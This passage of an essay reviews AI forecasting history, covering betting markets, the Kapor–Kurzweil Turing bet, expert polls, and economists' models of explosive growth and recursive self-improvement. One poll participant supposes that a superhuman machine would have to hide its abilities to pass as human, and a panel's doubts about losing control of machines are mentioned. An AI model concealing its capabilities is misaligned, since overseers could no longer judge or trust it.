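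A bet about a distant date ties up money for decades, so Hanson proposed investing the stakes. If they earn 7% a year for 20 years, the winning coupon pays $3.87 instead of $1. The 23 cents paid for the coupon would have grown to only 89 cents in the same investment.

Judging who won may also cost more than the bets are worth. Hanson proposed a lottery to solve this. Suppose traders hold $1,000 of coupons, the judges charge $10,000, and the rules let them take at most half of the money. The bank gambles the $1,000 on a one-in-twenty chance of $20,000. If it wins, the judges get their fee and the traders share the other $10,000. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and the bets don't need to be judged.

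Hanson illustrated this with an invented graduate student whose professor dismisses his theory. The student bets on it, and a senator notices the odds and asks why nobody is testing an idea with a 15% chance of being right. The student's university quietly bets enough money to push the odds down to 2%, and the senator drops the matter. Speculators later hire other students to redo the calculations, experiments prove the theory right, and the student turns $20,000 into $700,000. The story shows that holding down the price of a true claim is expensive. But the university's bets kept the odds low long enough for the senator to lose interest, and a company that wanted to keep regulators away from a risky technology might be satisfied with a similar delay.

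Hanson listed dozens of objections to betting markets, including how to handle claims such as "Nuclear war will destroy 90% of the world by 2020". As with Thiel's investments, a coupon on human extinction would be useless to its owner, and one on explosive growth would pay out when money mattered less. Prices could therefore understate the odds of both. This makes betting markets better suited to forecasting when a machine will pass some test than what will happen afterwards.

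### Real money on uploads

Most countries ban this kind of betting, so the first general website for it, the Foresight Exchange, used play money. On a later page, also called *Idea Futures*, Hanson reported that more than 1,500 players were betting on over 200 questions. He thought the odds were often too optimistic but did "pretty well considering". Pennock and Lawrence (2001), in a letter to *Science*, compared the site's past prices with outcomes and found that they matched well. But the site was just a few years old, so these results covered only questions that settled quickly. They are weak evidence of how well players can judge the odds of something thirty years away.

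The Foresight Institute ran a separate market for its senior associates, who used real money. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) gives the odds, where the lower number is the most anyone would pay for a $100 coupon and the higher one is the least anyone would accept:

| Claim | After the 1999 meeting | At the 2000 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | – | 52–55% |
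| Someone will be uploaded before 2030 | – | 20–60% |
| World output will double between 2025 and 2030 | 30–38% | 25–50% |
| Someone will win the Feynman Grand Prize by 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% |
| Someone will win it by 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% |
| Someone will win it by 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% |

A gap as wide as 20 to 60% mostly means that few people were trading. Members added only $1,300 at the 2000 meeting. One person, who was nearly certain that somebody would win the Feynman prize by 2015, bought every coupon offered below $90 until others pushed the prices back down.

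The prize was for building a tiny robot arm and a tiny computing device, and nobody had won it by 2020. The wrong forecast fits Hanson's impression that such markets were too optimistic, though one case isn't enough to prove a bias.

Hanson wrote the claim about world output because he thought that a doubling time of five years instead of fifteen would mark a fundamental change in the economy. The claim requires growth of about 15% a year. If output grew by 3% in the first year, it would have to grow by 18% in each of the other four. The first claim in the table also looks likely to fail, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that engineers trained on data, and nobody has uploaded a person. The traders had much the same hunch as Hanson that uploads would come first, but they may have got it from him, because he was at the meeting to help them use the software.

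### Kapor against Kurzweil

In *Bet 1*, the best-known bet from this period, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. If none has, Mitchell Kapor wins and the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he co-founded. If one has, Kurzweil wins and the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

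Kapor argued that people learn what it is to be human by having bodies, feelings and a place in the world. He thought much of this knowledge is never written down, so a machine that had only read about life couldn't fool a clever judge who kept asking about it. Kurzweil answered that scientists would copy the brain's design. Kapor's argument has held up poorly for conversation, since language models learned to write convincingly about pain and embarrassment from text alone. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, because engineers built those models without needing a map of the brain.

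Turing left the details of his test vague, so the two men wrote their own. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges spend two hours typing to each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the people.

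In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after short conversations in which it posed as a thirteen-year-old boy. Kurzweil had something to gain from agreeing, but he published a transcript to show how poor the program was. When he asked how many marbles there would be in a bowl, it replied "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the number. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected dubious claims to continue for a long time before a machine really passed.

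Claims about machines passing the test are stronger now. The computer scientist Bernardo Nunes Gonçalves argued that they had already passed it, as Agência FAPESP's *We are already living in one of the futures* (2025) reported. But only a formal session under the agreed rules can settle the bet, which runs to the end of 2029.

Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side of the bet an 85% chance in October 2025. In July 2025, users of Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, gave him 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. The Manifold question resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so someone has to organise the test sessions in time and enter a machine that claims to be human. Most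 companies train their chatbots to admit that they are machines.

### The first polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, most of whom expected human-level machines to take fifty years or more. Several more polls followed between 2006 and 2011. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel polled people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, in March 2009. Their paper *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports the results and describes two earlier polls. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports their poll at a conference that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011.

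| Poll | Who answered | What machines had to do | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Hand-picked academic AI researchers | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years away, 41% never |
| Bruce Klein, 2007 | 888 people online, mostly optimists about AI | Surpass human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at the conference | Pass the Turing test | Medians: 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
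| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 people at the conference | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Medians: 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that all three polls they discussed showed many informed people expecting human-level AI around mid-century. That is a strange reading of the first poll, in which 82% of the researchers thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away or impossible.

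People who pay to attend a conference on building general AI, such as AGI-09, probably think it can be built fairly soon. Of the 21 people in the AGI-09 poll, 17 were working on AI research, six of them as doctoral students. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, judged them expert but "probably highly selected for being optimistic". Most of the researchers polled in 2006 didn't work on general AI. Some may have avoided it because they thought it was hopeless, which would bias that poll toward pessimism.

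Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their participants were self-selected too. Only about 41% of the people they asked returned the form, and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. Philosophers and computer scientists gave similar answers, but 35 forms are too few to reveal anything except a very large difference, so this is only weak evidence that technical training doesn't help much with such forecasts.

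The pollsters also asked different questions, which partly explains the gap between 2040 and "never". A program can pass a Turing test without being able to do every job, and simulating "every aspect" of human intelligence might include simulating feelings that have no use at work.

### What the participants had in mind

The AGI-09 participants also gave median dates for a 50% chance of two other milestones: 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grader, and 2045 for Nobel-quality scientific work. They disagreed about the order in which milestones would arrive. One thought Nobel-level science might come before passing the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its abilities to pass as a person. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".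 That was a good warning, since language models now pass much harder exams and people still argue about what this proves.

With so few participants, small differences between milestones mean very little. A 2010 blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described it as odd that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years but only 38% expected one to match a third-grader in that time. That difference amounts to one of the 21 participants.

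Goertzel and colleagues were surprised that most of the experts didn't think $100 billion a year in extra funding would speed up progress much. Some thought it would slow the field down by turning researchers into administrators and directing money to a single approach. They recalled Japan's expensive, failed "fifth generation" project. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a typo on some forms gave the sum as $1 billion, but the participants moved their dates by only a few years either way.

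Their advice to spread modest sums over many approaches was sensible at the time, but the field advanced differently. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion a year, mostly on computers for neural networks, and built systems that can do things no program of 2009 could. Methods also improved as spending grew, so nobody can say how much progress either would have produced alone.

One participant predicted that within thirty years computers would do nearly all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour". Four of the 21 participants put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%. Many people in Oxford gave high odds to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

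Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents for a milestone that would mean human-level machines were at most five years away. The suggestions included a simulated monkey brain, a toddler-level AI, victory in an Oxford Union debate and a program that writes the world's best chess program. One respondent said the milestone had already been reached. With so little agreement on the final milestone, respondents were unlikely to agree on a date.

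One question could be checked a month later, when IBM's computer Watson played the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The participants' median forecast was a 64.5% chance that Watson would win, and it did.

### The panel and the founder

Mainstream AI researchers produced no date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel on long-term futures in 2008, led by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and their interim report recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines. They still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Their scepticism can't be checked against what happened because they gave no dates or odds.

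The forecasts of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, were much easier to check. He had published them on his blog for several years, and at the end of 2011 he left his estimate for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. In 2023, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, he gave human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within 13 years.

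Legg gave human-level AI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, while the median estimate at the Oxford conference was 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour Legg's estimate by five to one (50 to 10), but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the Oxford estimate by less than two to one (90 to 50). Bold forecasts like Legg's gain much more support from being right than they lose from being wrong, so a few famous successes are poor evidence that forecasters in general had any skill.

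There are good reasons to doubt technologists' skill at predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Weather forecasters improve because they make a forecast every day and learn the next day whether it was right. Nobody can practise that way on a single event decades away, and someone who knows how today's programs work still can't tell how many more discoveries are needed.

### Two ways to grade Kurzweil

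Kurzweil made enough short-term forecasts to be scored. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his books and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. A few years later, volunteers from Less Wrong graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in 1999 and found fewer than half of them true or mostly true. Other volunteers later graded his predictions for 2019 and marked most of them false.

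Kurzweil was grading himself, but leniency may not explain the whole gap. In 1999 he wrote that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009. Software that could translate speech existed by then, but few people used it on the phone. A grader could therefore mark the prediction nearly right for the technology or wrong for how many people used it. Splitting one idea into several predictions also changes the score, because a single success then counts several times.

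### What forecasters say now

Later polls are larger. In 2023, 1,714 AI researchers answered a survey listed by AI Impacts, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 24 years away. At the Oxford conference the date had been 2050, then 39 years away. In the 12 years between the polls, the date changed by only three years, instead of receding as it does in the common joke that AI is always twenty or thirty years in the future.

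The wording of the question still makes a large difference. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the same 2023 survey produced a median of 2116 when the question was about automating all human labour. The question that produced the 2047 date was roughly about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see why automating every job should take another 69 years after that. Many respondents probably hadn't compared their two answers.

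Dates on forecasting sites have moved faster. In *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a list AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, the sites' forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2031 to 2038. By July 2026, the Metaculus list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fully general one. To count as weakly general, a single system must be able to pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, solve language puzzles and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* (*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, 2021). The tests for a fully general system include a broad exam on which it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject, according to *Forecasting AGI*.

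*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. Its median expert chose 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record at such questions, chose 2047. The test was harder, because machines had to outdo a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job. Those dates also assume that such machines arrive before 2100, which the experts thought only 80% likely. The experts therefore gave about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, less than the people in Oxford had given in 2011 for an easier test. The Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

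The AI Futures Project extrapolates a trend, as Moravec did. It tracks the length of the tasks that machines can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace it grows a thousandfold in about three and a half years. Unlike Moravec's chart of computer prices, the trend measures what the software can do. But it also needs a threshold, and nobody knows how long a task a machine must handle before it can replace a researcher.

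### Right about what?

The early forecasters did best on hardware. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10^17 calculations a second between 2015 and 2024, and the American machine Summit did so in 2018. Forecasts about cheap computers are harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second. That is a little over half of Moravec's estimate for a brain, a speed he expected $1,000 to buy in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 360 times the card's speed in 2023.

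The card can do up to 1.8 × 10^15 calculations a second with very low-precision numbers, which are often precise enough for neural networks. By that measure, Moravec's forecast came true comfortably, but the card is a factor of 11 short of Kurzweil's. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 7 years with low-precision numbers and 17 years with ordinary ones.

Accurate hardware forecasts didn't guarantee accurate forecasts of what machines could do. Computers passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. The machines of 2026 can converse at length, write software and prove new theorems, but people disagree about whether this is human-level intelligence. Some old milestones are also ambiguous. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program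 that predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the prize went to the program's developers, the AGI-09 participants could disagree about whether their Nobel milestone has passed.

Economic forecasts have done worst so far, though most aren't due for decades. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast implied growth of about 12% a year by 2021, but the world economy is still growing at about 3%. Even people who forecast AI are far from agreeing that a boom will follow. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether output will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI, and in March 2025 its 171 forecasters gave that a 60% chance.

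The table sorts the main forecasts by what they were about.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | | |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10^14 calculations a second by 2004–2008 and 10^17 by 2015–2024 | Trend in supercomputers | Right both times |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing (10^14) in the 2020s | The retina and falling prices | Nearly met, or met with crude numbers |
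| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2023 | A curve through 49 machines | Missed |
| **Capability** | | | |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines in 1978 | A guess | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Neuron counts and electronics | Wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Near-human problem solving in several fields, 1995–2023 | A chain of estimated intervals | Arguably right, near the end of the range |
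| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Trend in hardware | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The necessary software by 2012 | "A wild guess" | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | A superhuman scientist within five years, given a Manhattan Project | Confidence in his own design | Untestable, since nobody funded it |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Brain research and falling prices | Open |
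| Hanson, 2008 | The first upload in about two to six decades | His view of brain modelling | Open until about 2068 |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 and on average in 2028 | His own probability estimate | Open |
| **Economy** | | | |
| Hanson, 1998 | Explosive growth near 2150 | Trend in savings | Open |
| Hanson, 2000 | An economy that doubles in weeks, within a century | Earlier growth modes | Open |
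| Kurzweil, 2001 | Growth rate doubles about every decade | Accelerating technology | Wrong so far |

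## What passed into later research and institutions

Most of the early forecasters predicted dates that proved wrong or have not yet arrived, but other people still used their ideas. Reference lists and acknowledgements record much of this influence. The effect of a connection is harder to judge when the only evidence is someone's memory of a party.

### People and money

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. They needed an investor who would tolerate a goal most people considered absurd. Hassabis has said in interviews that he expected only a minute or so with Peter Thiel at a party, so he brought up chess, which Thiel had also played seriously, and didn't pitch his company. Thiel invited him back to present his plans and became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

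Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's short social media post gave no details, so it is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky's help mattered. Hassabis might have found another investor without the Summit, but the search would probably have taken much longer, because few rich people in 2010 went to conferences about superintelligence.

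The link to later research is easier to document. In 2021 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a long report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Holden Karnofsky prompted the report. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, reviewed drafts, as did David Roodman and Ben Garfinkel, who had disagreed about the history of growth. Luke Muehlhauser, who was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012, sent comments.

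Open Philanthropy also funded some of the later work, including a 2023 review of the same question that Shulman and Davidson both commented on. These writers read one another's drafts, so agreement between their reports is weak evidence, although Davidson also got comments from academic economists outside the group.

### Two books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the arguments from the email lists to a much larger audience. Its treatment of takeoff comes down to one equation:

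rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If the machine does the work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence grows even faster, and if recalcitrance rises quickly enough, progress slows down. This clearly expresses the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance to settle it.

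Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded his 1994 paper on uploads into a description of a whole society, including its cities, workplaces and families. He expected its economy to double every month or so. Later economists used his growth equations, which don't require uploads, more than his description of society.

### From running a brain to training one

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil had estimated when a computer could run a brain. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a machine of similar ability, which is far more than it takes to run one, and when somebody would pay for it. She relied partly on her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had reviewed several methods of estimating the brain's computing power, including Moravec's, which was based on the retina. Carlsmith settled on about 10^15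 calculations a second, ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

According to Davidson, Cotra gave "transformative" AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, so her forecast depends on both when the AI arrives and how fast the economy grows afterwards. If machines could do every job by 2040 but the economy still grew by only 5% a year, they would not meet her definition.

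The economists Trammell and Korinek used Carlsmith's estimate for the brain in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised). They calculated that the world's Nvidia chips could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly as many as there are human researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as a brain. The number of virtual researchers the chips could support had been doubling every ten months. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain would give only 500,000, but at that pace the total would reach 10 million in less than four years. Kurzweil had used the same reasoning against Penrose, and he too assumed that suitable software would exist.

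### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson wrote his report to check Cotra's dates. Strong economic reasons to expect 3% annual growth until 2100 would rule out the 20 to 30% that she expected.

He responded to the best objection to continuous acceleration, that growth has not accelerated for decades. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop between people, ideas and output broke, and growth per person settled at about 2% a year. Machines that could do everything a worker does would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas.

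The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the older loop by comparing five regions that had lost contact with one another. Their order by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BC. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But it shows only that larger populations ended up with better technology, and is little help in judging whether growth was smooth or, as Hanson thought, came in steps.

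Davidson also found that the experts in the best survey available all thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Nobody had asked them specifically about explosive growth or advanced AI, so the survey is better evidence of what economists assume by default than of what they would say after considering the argument. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible this century but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

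### Economists meet the singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones ask under what conditions AI could make growth explode. They name Good, Vinge and Kurzweil as people who expected this. They cite Solomonoff's 1985 paper and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper for the mathematics of infinite growth, and take one of their definitions of AI from Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their reference list does not include Hanson.

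They took their tools from other economists. Joseph Zeira had modelled automation in 1998 as tasks passing from workers to machines. William Baumol had noticed in 1967 that an industry whose productivity rises quickly often shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming has, because spending shifts to industries where productivity is still hard to raise.

Together, these ideas imply that an economy's least productive tasks limit its output. Suppose machines make nine-tenths of all tasks free and the workers move into the remaining tenth. Output then rises tenfold and stops if the tasks can't replace one another at all, or a hundredfold if they can to some extent (an elasticity of substitution of one half). A bottleneck therefore rules out infinite output but still allows an enormous increase.

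In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles to a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income when there is almost nothing left for them to do, because the last few tasks are so valuable. Hanson had found a similar result in the version of his model with jobs lined up in order. Aghion and colleagues added a reason why a century of automation had left growth and labour's share of income roughly constant.

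For a machine that improves itself, they used

dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

where A is its level of intelligence. As with B in Roodman's model, A becomes infinite at a finite date only if φ is above zero. They doubted that φ is positive, because most evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find. AI might be a better fisherman, they wrote, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

An explosion can be far off even when φ is positive. If the growth rate starts at 2% a year, the model reaches infinity in 100 years when φ is 0.5 and in 500 years when it is 0.1. Knowing only that improvement feeds on itself therefore isn't enough to tell whether an explosion would come within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

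Aghion and colleagues also found that an explosion can happen before full automation. If tasks can replace one another more easily than in the weakest-link case, it can happen when machines do only half the work in production and half in research. In his copy of the chapter, Charles Jones later marked a step in the proof as wrong. He credited Philip Trammell with a correct proof and added that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced an elegant one.

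### What became of Hanson's model

Trammell is also the clearest link between Hanson and academic economics. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2020), an earlier and longer version of their review, presents a simpler version of Hanson's 2001 model. In this version, output depends on equipment, labour and land, and owners of capital can use it as equipment or, once wages are high enough, as robots that replace workers.

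Let a be the exponent on equipment and b the exponent on labour, with land making up the rest. If the productivity of capital improves at rate q, long-run growth before and after the change is

before: q · a / (1 − a)

after: q · (a + b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and q = 5%, growth jumps from 2.1% to 45%. If land matters twice as much, so that b is 0.5, growth jumps only to 20%. The size of the jump depends largely on how heavily production relies on resources in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek later noted that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, which favours a large jump, although that share could rise if everything else became plentiful.

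Later researchers kept Hanson's point that the adoption of machine workers doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough, because as long as someone can build them at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. They also kept his result that human workers' share of income falls towards zero.

The main correction is to Hanson's prediction that wages would collapse, which depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as everyone else, and there is enough capital for everyone, wages don't change. If their skills differ, people can specialise and total pay rises, though some workers still lose. Scarce land makes the outcome worse. If land's share is 5% and all progress goes into machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between people and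 machines is below 20. At 20, making machines 1% cheaper leads firms to use 20% more of them for each worker. The collapse therefore requires machines that are extremely close substitutes for people, and Hanson expected it because copied brains would be.

Trammell and Korinek also distinguished automating production from automating research. Using estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy, they calculated that automating research alone would raise long-run productivity growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But progress has been much easier in computer chips, where performance grew about five times as fast as the number of researchers.

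Hanson asked the Extropians for this figure in 1998. At that ratio, the series in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay still reaches infinity, but after 4.7 years instead of four. The estimate supports Yudkowsky's argument only if chip designers' work depends little on progress in other industries, and if factories and experiments can keep up with the designers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite Hanson as an early attempt to quantify such growth, though they give his later growth rate as 40% when his figure was 45%. In Hanson's model, growth accelerates only while computer prices keep falling. Their model removes this dependence, so growth can exceed 30% a year even with constant computer prices and no technological progress.

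The difference comes from land, which is fixed in Hanson's model. Doubling the machines and workers therefore yields less than double the output, and an economy that only adds machines eventually slows down. Erdil and Besiroglu leave land out of this calculation, so doubling the machines and workers exactly doubles output. The stock of machines can then keep growing forever at a constant rate, which depends on the cost of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put that cost at about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and current hardware prices.

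| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output the economy must invest for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $5,000 | 9% |

Rich countries often invest a fifth of their output, so the third row is well within reach if the software exists. But the calculation assumes that the machines lose much less than 30% of their value each year, which is optimistic for computer chips, and that software can match the brain's efficiency.

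Erdil and Besiroglu added a second argument for explosive growth. If AI workers also do research, doubling the inputs eventually improves technology too, so output more than doubles. With Bloom and colleagues' figures, output would still more than double even if doubling all the physical inputs without new technology raised it by only about 60%. They considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce energy and customers who prefer human services. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

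### Would economists have got there anyway?

Economists had the main ideas behind these arguments long before the Extropians list. David Ricardo warned in 1821 that machinery could harm workers. Trammell and Korinek open their 2020 review with Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that AI would soon replace all human labour, and they trace the idea that high wages encourage automation to the historian H. J. Habakkuk in 1962. Zeira published his model in 1998, the year Hanson wrote the first draft of his, and nothing in the later papers suggests that either relied on the other.

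Aghion and colleagues' chapter would probably look much the same if Hanson had never written about machine intelligence. Their model builds on work by Zeira and Baumol, and Hanson was also using standard growth theory, so a similar result doesn't show that they borrowed from him. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, say that Hanson inspired one of their models, and they follow his treatment of land in another.

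The technologists had more influence on which questions economists asked. Economists had other reasons to study automation, but infinite growth at a finite date is an odd thing to model, and Aghion and colleagues say directly that they took the idea from people who wrote about the singularity. They concluded that the two best-known dates referred to different things, reading Vinge as expecting growth to become infinite and Kurzweil as expecting it to keep speeding up but stay finite.

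Not everything the technologists wrote was useful to economists. Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2011 Oxford poll with Bostrom, published an overview of singularity models in 2013. Trammell and Korinek say that most of those models did not explain how the technology would fit into an ordinary economy. Hanson had complained about this gap in the 1990s, and it is a large part of why his paper was still worth rebuilding twenty years later.

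### Does the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct attempt to use data to answer whether self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion. It credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and Good with the argument behind it. It also disputes Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short.

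They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. To find out, they multiply three numbers:

1. How much better algorithms get when research effort rises. Both roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
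3. How many points the index rises when algorithms improve. This is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that brought little clear benefit to programmers, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

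These figures also show how much the loop already contributes. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.56, so each step of progress leads to a bit more than half of another. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this is a reaction that dies out, though the original step and those that follow it add up to 2.3 times the original. The next table repeats the calculation for other gains in productivity over the same 16 points.

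| Research becomes | Gain per point | Further progress from each step | Total from one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as productive | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Twice as productive | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times as productive | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 11.7 times as productive | 15% | 1 | No limit |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and their work is only one part of research, which also needs computers for experiments.

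The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. In one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort only tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining, but a twofold gain would not. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. They call their calculation very rough, and the companies have not published the figures that would improve it.

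The laboratories' own measurements mostly show increases. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions by people and by its models, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and using a hundred times as much computing doesn't necessarily produce a hundred times as much useful work. The companies also have an interest in appearing to be ahead of their rivals.

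The weakest-link argument also applies inside a laboratory. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the step AI has not improved accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help first with work whose results a program can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and later with work that is harder to measure, such as choosing a promising idea.

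Another paper from the same month, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), bears on whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. In its model, shared improvements make progress self-amplifying across a group of developers even when it isn't within any one of them. Suppose each advance at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of another there and 0.5 at the competitor, which copies it. The total is 1.1, so progress across the two companies accelerates, although each alone would slow down. Hanson had expected leaks between competitors to keep any one of them from getting far ahead. Leaks have that effect in this model, but they can also start the explosion that he thought unlikely.

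### Little of it shows in the economy

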